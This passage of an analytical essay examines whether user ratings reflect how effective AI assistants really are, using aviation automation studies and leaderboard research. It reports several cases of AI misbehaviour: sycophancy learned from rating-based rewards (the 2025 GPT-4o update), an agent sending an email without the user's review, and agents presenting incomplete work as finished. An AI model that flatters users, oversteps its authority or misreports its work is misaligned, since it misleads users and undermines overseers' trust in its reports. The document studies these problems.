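with quality and agreement both between 0 and 1. An answer of quality 0.6 that fully agrees with the user scores 1.1. A perfect answer that disagrees scores 1.0, so training favours the worse answer. Under this formula, full agreement can make up for any loss of quality smaller than 0.5.

Developers usually combine several rewards. If ratings make up a share *m* of the total and a direct measure of quality makes up the rest, the combined reward is

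quality + 0.5*m* × agreement.

The answer of quality 0.6 now beats the perfect one only if *m* is above 0.8, but an agreeable answer of quality 0.9 beats it if *m* is above 0.2. As a developer gives ratings more weight, training first replaces the best answers with slightly worse ones that agree with the user, a change that may be hard to notice in testing.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it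 had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Ratings misled OpenAI a second time when it was deciding whether to release the update. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the company's automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well.

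OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It still considered ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback after the release helped alert the company to the problem.

The good results on the automated tests are not surprising. Suppose quality and agreement vary independently and by the same amount, and a developer uses the formula above to pick the highest-rated of 32 answers. On average, the chosen answer will be about 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical one, compared with 2.1 if the developer had selected for quality alone. It will also be about 0.9 standard deviations more agreeable. Training on ratings can therefore improve a model overall and still make it more sycophantic. This does the most harm when the user is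 wrong, because a good answer then has to disagree.

Anthropic has records of which conversations users rated well. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for ones that could weaken users' own judgement by leading them to believe something false, leave a moral judgement to the AI or hand over a personal decision, such as what to write to a partner. Anthropic estimates that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations are severe cases, depending on the subject.

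Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that the user had acted, or made a moral judgement, against their own values.

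One explanation is that people who regret sending a message know something went wrong, while people who still hold a false belief do not. The low ratings are less informative than they seem, though, because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's expressions of regret. The comparison also cannot show that the risky answers caused the high ratings. People who look to an AI for reassurance may rate it highly whatever it says, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply.

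The researchers also tested whether training would make the problem worse. They used a *preference model*, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer and can supply the reward in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite a harmful answer, and the researchers picked the response that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger groups of them. The share of harmful answers among those picked hardly changed as the groups grew, whereas it would have risen if the preference model had tended to score harmful answers higher.

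Training on users' preferences therefore does not always make an assistant's behaviour worse. Developers had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have partly offset the pull towards agreement. But the model did not reduce the share of harmful answers either. The test could have missed a small effect, because the prompts were artificial and the AI that classified the answers sometimes put responses with no apparent difference into different categories.

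### Whether aviation has a counterpart

Engineers do not ordinarily train cockpit automation on pilots' approval. A language model often receives the user's opinion in the same message as the question, whereas an altimeter has no information about what altitude the pilot believes the aircraft is at, so it cannot shift its reading to match. Aviation research can explain why people rely too much on a system that seems competent, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did, but it offers no close parallel to a system that learns to seem competent from its users' reactions.

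The nearest parallel is the fine-tuning in the balancing experiment, which used people's corrections instead of their ratings but could also teach an assistant its users' mistakes. After the fine-tuning, fewer people reported low trust, but the reinforcement-learning assistants often lost their advantage in preventing crashes. The groups were too small to show that the fine-tuning caused either change.

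A manufacturer could create a slower version of the loop by adjusting an alarm until pilots stopped complaining. Pilots would notice the quieter cockpit long before they noticed any increase in missed hazards, so their ratings would probably improve whether or not the change made flying safer.

Lee and See's equation for trust leaves out this loop. In their equation, only the person adjusts, so experience with the automation corrects excessive trust. A model trained on ratings also changes, and if users reward agreement, more experience with it may not bring their trust closer to its real reliability.

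## Cockpit conditions that general assistants lack

Pilots are better placed than most users of AI assistants to learn how far to trust a machine. Airlines select and train them, and their automation does a fixed job, with a failure rate that engineers have tested. They often find out quickly when something goes wrong, they fly with a second pilot, and they report incidents for others to learn from. They are also required to use some systems, and the software rarely changes. Someone who asks a chatbot for tax advice at home may have none of these advantages. But several of them protect pilots less than one might expect, so their absence does not always explain why people misjudge AI assistants.

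### Training and the habit of checking

Pilots learn to fly before they rely on automation, and regulators limit how long they can go without practice. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, the limit is six months for pilots who want to keep flying under instrument rules. A pilot who doubts the autopilot can therefore usually fly without it, and has learned what it is for and when to switch it off. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar area of law has no such skill and may have to judge the answer by how convincing it sounds.

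The balancing experiment cannot show how much this matters, because its participants were healthy adults, not a sample of pilots. Pilots might have trusted the arrows more, because they learn to follow their instruments when their senses disagree, or less, because they are more confident in their own control. Parasuraman and Riley warn that large differences between individuals make it hard to predict who will use automation. Nobody has tested whether the balancing results apply to a cockpit or to a text assistant.

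Even trained pilots can trust automation too much. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied two kinds of error among pilots of aircraft with computerised displays. Pilots make an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the automation did not report it, and a *commission error* when they follow a false indication without checking it or despite evidence against it. The researchers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. They may have been more careful people to begin with, so the result does not show that feeling accountable improves performance.

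Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. A pilot who acted on a false warning could therefore sincerely report having confirmed it. This is another reason to be careful with what users say about an assistant after using it.

Expertise had a similar limit among professionals who built a predictive model with an AI agent. Ma and colleagues asked them afterwards how their model worked. The eight with more data-science expertise scored 51% on average and the others 22%, but three of the eight scored zero. One of those three had handed the work to several subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

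Checking also took time. After half an hour, participants who understood their model well had completed 30% of the required work, compared with 76% for those who understood it poorly. Two designers finished everything but could not explain any of it. An airline can build time for checks into its procedures, but people using a general assistant have to use their own time, often with a deadline approaching.

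### One function or many

A system that holds an aircraft at a set altitude does the same job on every flight, so its past performance is good evidence of how it will perform next. A general assistant's record is harder to use because its tasks vary. Someone who has seen it write a hundred good emails has learned little about whether it can find a bad clause in a lease.

People seem to trust AI more for some tasks than others. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered one activity from each of nine areas of life. Average trust in an AI agent ranged from 2.49 out of 5 for mental health and emotional support to 3.33 for learning. Across all activities, people trusted an AI agent working alone less (3.02) than a human worker (3.41) or a human and AI working together (3.43).

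People who trusted the agent more also wanted it to do more of the task. But they were imagining the agents, so their ratings reflect what they expected of AI, not how well any agent performed.

In Pochampally, An and Chen's *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), twenty computer science students gave five tasks to OpenClaw, a real agent that can read and write files and send messages. After each task they rated it on five-point scales.

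| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment was ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students mentioned this as a risk. One acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Trust did not fall in the same way for the assignment, although a mistake there could have affected a grade. The agent only identified the right file, so the student could check it before submitting anything.

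Pochampally and colleagues conclude that the students objected to the agent exceeding its authority, not to the quality of its work. The students' near-universal complaint supports this, but the email task also had the lowest success rating, so a disappointing email could explain some of the fall in trust. The tasks also differed in several ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot say which difference mattered most.

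The paper describes the students' trust as "calibrated" to each task, but the evidence does not establish this. Average trust in the other four tasks varied by only 0.15 points, and the researchers did not compare it with the agent's reliability on each task. The students clearly reacted to an action they could not undo, but the study does not show whether they could tell which tasks the agent was good at.

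The survey seems to show the opposite for email, since communication had the largest share of answers (25%) in favour of leaving the whole task to AI. But people may be happy to hand over the work as long as they keep the last step. One of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted an agent to find an appointment time but ask before confirming it.

However, people explicitly asked for review, approval or the final decision in only 8.8% of the written answers. When Pochampally and colleagues asked their students directly whether they preferred to approve important actions, the average answer was 4.60 out of 5. People may take approval for granted until an agent acts without it, or they may readily agree that they want it when asked about it.

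In a cockpit, designers decide in advance what the automation may do without approval, and pilots learn those limits in training. Users of a general agent may learn its limits only when it does something unexpected. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file they had not asked for.

### Known failure rates

Telling people that a system sometimes fails does not ensure that they check it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered a simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

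| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| False instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses overall, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid followed about two-thirds of its false instructions, even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they thought its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. A questionnaire about reliability would have suggested that they trusted the aid too little, although their behaviour showed misuse.

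Students who thought the aid gave more false instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −.44). The discussion section of Skitka's report describes the opposite relationship, but the correlations in its table are negative. Doubt may have led these students to check the gauges, or they may have noticed more of the aid's mistakes because they were already checking.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presents this research as cause for alarm about cockpit design. But students with the aid did better overall, because its help with 88 events outweighed the harm on the other 12. If the aid had failed on a share *e* of events, and students had responded in the same way, it would have changed their accuracy by about

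0.13(1 − e) − 0.52e.

The gain is five percentage points at the actual failure rate of 12%, and it disappears at about 20%. A manufacturer that has tested its aid can work out whether the aid fails less often than that. Users of a general assistant usually cannot, because the failure rate depends on what they ask.

Experience is a poor substitute for testing when failures are rare. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, about 90% of people who use it 100 times will never see it fail. They will have good reason to trust it, but they can't tell from experience whether it fails once in 1,000 uses or once in a million. That difference matters far more for calculating a drug dose than for choosing a film.

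### Feedback and changing confidence

A pilot cannot judge from an average failure rate whether to follow the advice on the screen now. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether more specific information would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also received continual updates on its confidence.

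Pilots who received the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it was not working.

Such updates can help even when the aid's advice stays the same. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time when it is confident and 65% when it is not, and each happens equally often, so its average accuracy is 80%. A pilot who is right 75% of the time alone and knows only the aid's average does best to follow every suggestion, and will be right 80% of the time. If the pilot can see the aid's confidence, follows it only when it is confident, and uses their own judgment otherwise, they will be right 85% of the time.

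The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment also got quick feedback. They could see when the aircraft was not responding as they wanted and try something else. A person who follows a chatbot's career advice may wait years to see the result.

Informative hedges could help users of general assistants in the same way, but only if those users have a better alternative when the assistant is unsure. A pilot can fly by hand, and a programmer can run a test. Someone who knows nothing about a subject may have no better option than the uncertain answer.

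### A second pilot

In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs worked together on the simulated flights. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind than the students working alone. Pairs would be expected to make fewer errors if their members' lapses were independent. For example, if each person missed half of an aid's false instructions, both would miss only a quarter of them.

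Skitka also tested three ways of encouraging people to check the aid's instructions. Telling them that they must verify the instructions had no significant effect, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Training that explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids did help. Participants who received it followed an average of 2.6 of the 6 false instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid had failed to announce. A notice below a chat window that an AI can make mistakes is more like the "Verify" prompt than the training, so it may do little to make people check.

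These student pairs were not much like an airline crew, because the copilots had multiplication problems to solve and only the pilots could press the buttons. Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe how airlines developed crew resource management, which teaches crews to draw on everyone's knowledge, after accidents in which the crew was at fault. Airlines had therefore already learned that having two pilots was not enough. Skitka mentions a related simulation in which two-pilot crews still made these errors, but it had no single pilots for comparison, so it could not show how much a trained colleague helps.

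Most people use a general assistant alone. They could ask a colleague to look at the answer, but the colleague may assume the user has already checked it. A second AI model is quicker to consult, but its agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Learning from other people's incidents

Incident reports give pilots evidence they could not gather for themselves. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, and 5,000 pilots each use the system 200 times a year. A single pilot has about a 2% chance of meeting the fault that year, but the pilots together will meet it about 100 times. Even if they report only one case in ten, investigators will have about ten to examine. The manufacturer can then correct the fault, or the airline can tell its pilots when to expect it.

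Developers of AI assistants may have far more data than this, in records of millions of conversations. They can also act quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update within days. But a wrong answer that nobody questions looks like a success in the records, whereas radar shows when an aircraft leaves its assigned altitude even if the pilot doesn't report it. Without shared reports, users have to rely on their own experience and the stories they hear.

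### Required use

Required use interrupts a loop in which people avoid a system they distrust and keep distrusting it because they don't use it. A pilot who doubts a collision-avoidance system still has to respond to it and may come to see its value. However, the radar recordings from European airspace showed that pilots do not always respond correctly, despite the rule.

When use is voluntary, the people who trust an assistant most are likely to be the ones who keep using it. Suppose 60 of an assistant's 100 users rate their trust at 8 out of 10 and the other 40 rate it at 3, for an average of 6. If 30 of the users with low trust leave, the average rises to about 7.3, although nobody's rating has changed and the assistant is no better. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who trusted an agent more were also more likely to say they would pay for it, so a survey of paying customers would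 probably overstate how much users in general trust it.

Even when people can choose whether to use an AI assistant, their use is not a reliable measure of trust. Ma and colleagues found that professionals' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work. Some employers also require AI tools, which leaves office workers with less choice, as pilots have, but usually without the training and testing found in aviation.

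### Software that stays the same

Past performance is useful evidence only while the system stays much the same. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people need to readjust their trust when a system's performance fluctuates. This is difficult when a developer can replace the model behind an assistant overnight without changing the assistant's name or appearance.

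Suppose an update raises an assistant's error rate from 5% to 10%. Even a user who knew the old rate and correctly checked every answer would need 150 to 200 answers to have a good chance of telling the change from bad luck. At five answers a day, that would take at least a month, and the assistant might be updated again before then. Improvements are just as hard to detect, so someone who gave up on an assistant a year ago may still be judging it by a version that has since been replaced.

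An airline that changes its flight software can notify and train pilots before they use it. Developers of general assistants could at least announce which tasks an update affects, but they may not know. An update that improves a model's programming may also change its medical advice, and no test covers everything people ask.

### Europe's proposed rules for AI in aviation

Aviation regulators are trying to extend some of these conditions to AI. In November 2025, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes this as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI and reports that the public consultation lasts three months.

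EASA's proposal distinguishes AI that assists a person (Level 1) from AI that works with a person as a team (Level 2). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. It also invited comments until 12 August 2026 on a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper.

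EASA uses "trustworthiness" to mean the qualities a system should have before people depend on it, which is different from how much a pilot trusts it. A system's popularity doesn't establish whether it meets the specifications, so the proposal gives developers no basis for using approval ratings as evidence of safety.

### Which findings carry over

Findings about general human limits carry over to general assistants more easily than findings that depend on how aviation trains people and tests machines. The table gives a judgement on each main finding.

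| Aviation finding | Does it transfer to general assistants? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When hazards are rare, most warnings can be false even if the system is accurate | Yes | The arithmetic is the same for any system that gives warnings. |
| People follow wrong advice even when they could check it | Yes | Pilots, students and users of AI advice have all done so. |
| Reminders to verify have little effect | In part | The evidence comes from students who had perfectly reliable gauges to check. Users of AI often have no such reference. |
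| People approve actions without noticing unexpected consequences | In part | General agents can take a wider range of unexpected actions, but the evidence comes from pilots using flight computers. |
| Experienced people resist advice that differs from their own plan | In part | Many users of general assistants have no plan of their own. |
| Seeing an aid's changing confidence helps people use it well | In part | The assistant's confidence must match its accuracy, and the user needs an alternative when it is low. |
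| Experience brings trust closer to reliability | In part | Users must notice errors, repeat similar tasks and have software that stays much the same. Training on user approval can also work against it. |
| Frequent false alarms make people distrust a useful system | Not for ordinary answers | Pilots notice most false alarms, but users miss many wrong answers, so they are more likely to trust the assistant too much. |
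| F-16 pilots came to accept a system that takes over the controls | No | That system has one tested function, trained users and rescues that everyone can see. |

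## What a user rating can tell an evaluator

Evaluators of general assistants seldom have the tested failure rates and incident reports that aviation has, but they can easily collect user ratings. A rating is direct evidence of what users think of an assistant, but only indirect evidence of how effective it is. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely ratings match effectiveness across assistants and on what else affects the ratings.

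### From choices to a ranking

Many evaluators ask users to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one. The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into a ranking by giving each assistant a score. If assistants A and B have scores a and b, the chance that a user chooses A is

P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Suppose users choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Scores of 1.50 for A, 0.41 for B and 0 for C fit these results. Raising e to those powers gives about 4.5, 1.5 and 1, so A's chance against B is 4.5 / (4.5 + 1.5), or 75%, and B's chance against C is 1.5 / (1.5 + 1), or 60%. The model predicts that users will choose A over C 82% of the time (4.5 / 5.5), even if nobody has compared them. Real votes rarely fit perfectly, so a computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely.

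Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding the same number to all three scores leaves every prediction unchanged. The ranking therefore cannot show whether the top assistant helps anyone, and all three assistants could leave users worse off than if they had worked alone.

Giving each assistant a single score is also a simplification. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Users chose the larger Llama 3 model over the smaller one in 64.7% of decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% expected from the two models' results against other opponents. Votes between related models were generally more one-sided than the scores predicted, perhaps because users judge near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the ranking, but a developer who wants to know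 whether a new version beats the old one should compare the two directly.

### What a correlation is worth

Suppose that ratings and effectiveness both follow bell curves across many assistants and are jointly normal, with correlation ρ. An evaluator takes two assistants at random and picks the one with the higher rating. The chance that it is also the more effective one is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. The gap in ratings and the gap in effectiveness between the two assistants also have correlation ρ, and the formula gives the chance that both gaps point the same way.

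| Correlation between ratings and effectiveness | Chance that the higher-rated assistant is more effective |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 44% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 80% |

Even with a correlation of 0.5 between user ratings and measured effectiveness, an evaluator who picks the higher-rated of two assistants will pick the less effective one a third of the time. A wide gap in ratings is better evidence than a narrow one. At that correlation, the higher-rated assistant is more effective 58% of the time if the gap is half a standard deviation of the assistants' ratings, and 79% of the time if it is two standard deviations.

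The correlation used in the formula has to be calculated across assistants. Most of the pooled correlations between trust or satisfaction and results compare different people, so using them gives only a rough guide.

More ratings help up to a point. Suppose the correlation between assistants' average ratings and their effectiveness would be 0.5 if every assistant had unlimited raters, and that individual users' ratings of an assistant vary twice as much as the assistants' averages do. An evaluator comparing two assistants with one rating each would pick the more effective one 57% of the time. Four ratings each would raise this to about 62% and 100 ratings each to 66%, but no number of ratings would raise it above 67%.

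Collecting more votes reduces random error but not bias, so it can make an evaluator more confident in a wrong ranking. If two assistants are equally effective but users choose the more talkative one 55% of the time, 100 votes give a confidence interval of about 45% to 65%, and the evaluator will probably conclude that the two are tied. With 10,000 votes, the interval narrows to 54% to 56%, and the evaluator will confidently rank the more talkative assistant higher.

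### How leaderboards handle length and style

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The prompts are realistic, but nobody checks whether the winning answer was correct or helped the visitor.

Long, heavily formatted answers tend to win. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe Arena's response, which adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

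log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + γz.

Here z is a difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much that difference sways voters. For length, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, so 40 words against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a tiny one. Similar terms cover headings, lists and bold text, but length had the largest effect. Arena later tried adding emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time.

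These adjustments can change the ranking. In *RSI Arena* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same starting point, and visitors compared the models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share was 57% when the answers were similar in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Before adjustment, NVIDIA's version of the model led the best agent-trained one by 1,182 points to 1,161, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes. After adjustment they were level, at 1,094 and 1,095.

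Adjusting for length can overcorrect, because some long answers are better. In the first round, more than a fifth of the lowest-rated model's answers were under 150 characters, and some of these presumably left out things people needed. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their analysis is observational, so it cannot separate the appeal of length from the value of the content that makes an answer long, such as worked reasoning.

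The formula can also remove too little because it has no term for agreement. A model that flattered people in short, plain sentences would keep its whole advantage in the ratings.

An average adjustment also hides differences between people. Chen (2026) found in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that people's ratings were tied to an answer's length, its formatting and whether it contained a refusal at least as strongly as to text-based measures of the qualities people said they valued. But people who had asked for shorter answers in written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings. Their comments were a better guide to how they weighted length than their stated priorities were.

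### Whether votes follow other measures

Huang and colleagues also tested each model on benchmarks, which measure how well a model performs alone, not its effectiveness. Across the ten models, benchmark progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of .73. If the formula above applied, the higher-rated of two models would have the better benchmark results about 76% of the time.

User ratings are less useful for choosing between close competitors. If the models differed only half as much in benchmark performance, and nothing else changed, the correlation between ratings and performance would fall to about .47, and the chance that the higher-rated of two models performs better would fall to about 66%. Buyers usually face this harder choice because they have already ruled out the weak models.

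The agents then received the votes on their own models and had three more days of training. Ratings rose for eight of the ten models relative to NVIDIA's, but the correlation between changes in ratings and changes in benchmark scores was −.19. With only ten models, any correlation weaker than about .65 could be due to chance, so this result does not show that the changes were unrelated.

The votes could miss an increase in how much a model helped with harmful requests, because visitors who asked ordinary questions had no reason to notice it. One model's rating rose by 68 points relative to NVIDIA's, while its score on a test of such help rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

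### Critiques of Arena and its corrections

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately on Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say so in the paper.

Choosing the version with the best score inflates that score, even if every vote is honest. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and chance typically shifts each score by 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Votes collected after the company chooses a version do not have this problem. In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of models it had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough votes came in after release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

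Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Such data can help a company train for the leaderboard. In their experiment, raising the Arena share of a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test of similar prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. Part of that gain may be real progress on the questions Arena visitors ask, but it may not extend to other work.

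Other critics have examined how stable and secure the rankings are. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) showed that removing very few votes could reorder the leading models. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that open leaderboards based on the Bradley-Terry model can be manipulated. Arena now gives each model a range of possible ranks, but the range accounts only for sampling error.

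Arena has corrected some biases as it found them. In September 2025 it began filtering out people with abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 it started counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat, and found two new biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term to its statistical model for each bias. An evaluator can correct a bias this way only after thinking to look for it.

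Arena has largely stopped relying on choices between pairs to evaluate agents. Since June 2026 it has assigned models to users' tasks at random and compared the results. Because the assignment is random, differences between models are unlikely to come from differences between their users. Arena originally measured whether users marked the task as a success, whether they praised or complained, whether the agent carried out corrections, how fast the agent recovered from failed commands, and whether it tried to use tools that did not exist.

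These measures also had flaws. The scores for corrections and for failed commands originally counted only what happened after something had gone wrong, so an agent that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed both scores in autumn 2026. Several measures still depend on what users notice. Arena found that agents occasionally present incomplete work as finished, and a user who believes such an agent may praise it. Arena responded in October 2026 with a separate index of problems such as deceptive completion and unauthorised actions. Arena's comparison does not include users doing the same task without an agent, so it ranks agents but does not measure how much any of them helps.

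### Language models in place of human raters

Human votes take time to collect, so evaluators often ask a language model to judge answers instead. In Huang and colleagues' study, one benchmark scored by a language model ranked the ten models almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of .95. A judge this close to human opinion can predict votes quickly, but it provides little independent evidence of effectiveness because it probably shares many of the voters' biases.

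A model's trust ratings can also differ from its choices. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight models from 2024 or earlier to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks. Every model gave the expert the higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. The researchers then showed the models ten predictions from each, with the correct answers, and asked them to bet on one. The expert and the algorithm were each the better predictor in half of the trials, but the models bet on the algorithm more often, in some tasks about 70% of the time.

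The two results may be consistent. The language models had no information about performance when they gave their ratings, and a record of results is a good reason to change one's mind. But they often bet on the algorithm even when the record showed it was worse. For those trials, the researchers' statistical model implies that, in a typical task, smaller language models made this mistake about 68% of the time and larger ones about 26%.

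The pattern did not last when Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 models. The average gap in stated trust was close to zero, and the models were much better at identifying the stronger predictor. The newer models also favoured algorithms slightly more in their ratings than in their bets, which reversed the earlier difference. An evaluator who uses a model as a stand-in for users has to check it against real users again whenever the model changes, since a model that judges the evidence better than people do may be worse at predicting what they will trust.

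### What ratings add to task scores

An assistant can help only if people use it. Mayer and colleagues argue on this basis for measuring preferences alongside performance, since whether people adopt AI partners depends on whether they accept them. Suppose one assistant saves ten minutes per use, but people use it for only 30% of their tasks. Another saves six minutes, and people use it for 80%. Averaged over all tasks, the second saves 4.8 minutes per task and the first saves 3. The first would still score higher in a laboratory test that made people use the assistant for every task.

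Ratings can also reveal faults that a task score leaves out. In Huang and colleagues' first round, the model with the best score on a mathematics competition came eighth of ten with human voters. It reasoned at such length that in 8.6% of its answers it reached the limit before replying, and the software had to force a final answer. The long reasoning improved its mathematics score, but people who had asked everyday questions sometimes got a short or abrupt reply, and their low ratings reflected this real fault.

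The same reasoning applies to adjustments for style. A leaderboard that removes the effect of loading time compares the answers more fairly, but people using a slow assistant still have to wait. Evaluators should adjust for loading time if they want to know which model writes better answers, and leave its effect in the ratings if they are choosing a product.

A user's rating measures success directly when the goal is something the user will enjoy, such as a birthday poem. It doesn't directly measure whether an assistant correctly answered a question about the safety of taking two medicines together.

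### Designing a better comparison

A study that compares people's trust in two assistants with the assistants' effectiveness needs a period in which participants work without either, as a baseline. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) tested students before and after they used ChatGPT but had no control group, and its researchers acknowledge that this made it hard to tell whether ChatGPT had caused any change.

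Each participant could do some tasks alone, some with assistant A and some with assistant B. These three conditions can be ordered in six ways, and assigning equal numbers of people to each order keeps practice from favouring one assistant. Participants need a different set of tasks for each condition, and the evaluator should rotate the sets so that no assistant always gets the easy one. A large pool of tasks matters as much as a large group of people. If everyone solves the same five problems, recruiting more people will not show whether the result holds for other problems. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, note that most formulas for sample size don't account for this.

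The evaluator should measure the outcome independently of the participants' opinions, for example by counting crashes, correct diagnoses or programs that pass hidden tests. The evaluator should also measure how often people follow good advice separately from how often they follow bad advice. Suppose two assistants are each right in 80 of 100 cases, and people follow each one 70 times. They follow 64 right answers and 6 wrong ones from the first assistant, and 56 right and 14 wrong from the second. The overall rate is the same, but people are using the first assistant much better.

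Participants could rate their trust before they learn their results and again afterwards. If the ratings change sharply, the first ones probably reflected something other than performance. Participants should also use each assistant over several sessions, because early ratings may reflect novelty or unfamiliarity. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how a platform can mistake what people choose in the moment for what they value on reflection. Asking participants a week later which assistant they would keep gives them time to reflect.

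The number of raters a study needs depends on the size of the difference it is meant to detect. Researchers often call half a standard deviation a moderate difference. If trust ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, a moderate difference is 0.6 points. The table shows roughly how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. The last two rows assume a correlation of .5 between each person's ratings of the two assistants.

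| Design | Small difference (0.3) | Moderate difference (0.5) | Large difference (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people rate each assistant | 350 (175 each) | 128 (64 each) | 52 (26 each) |
| The same people rate both | 90 | 34 | 15 |
| The same people choose one of the two | 140 | 50 | 20 |

Having the same people rate both assistants saves the most effort, because each person's general tendency to give high or low ratings cancels out. Asking people only which assistant they prefer requires more people than asking them to rate both, because a choice doesn't record how strong the preference was. Repeated votes from the same person add less information than votes from new people. If 20 people each vote 50 times, and each person's votes have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 votes carry about as much information as 93 votes from different people.

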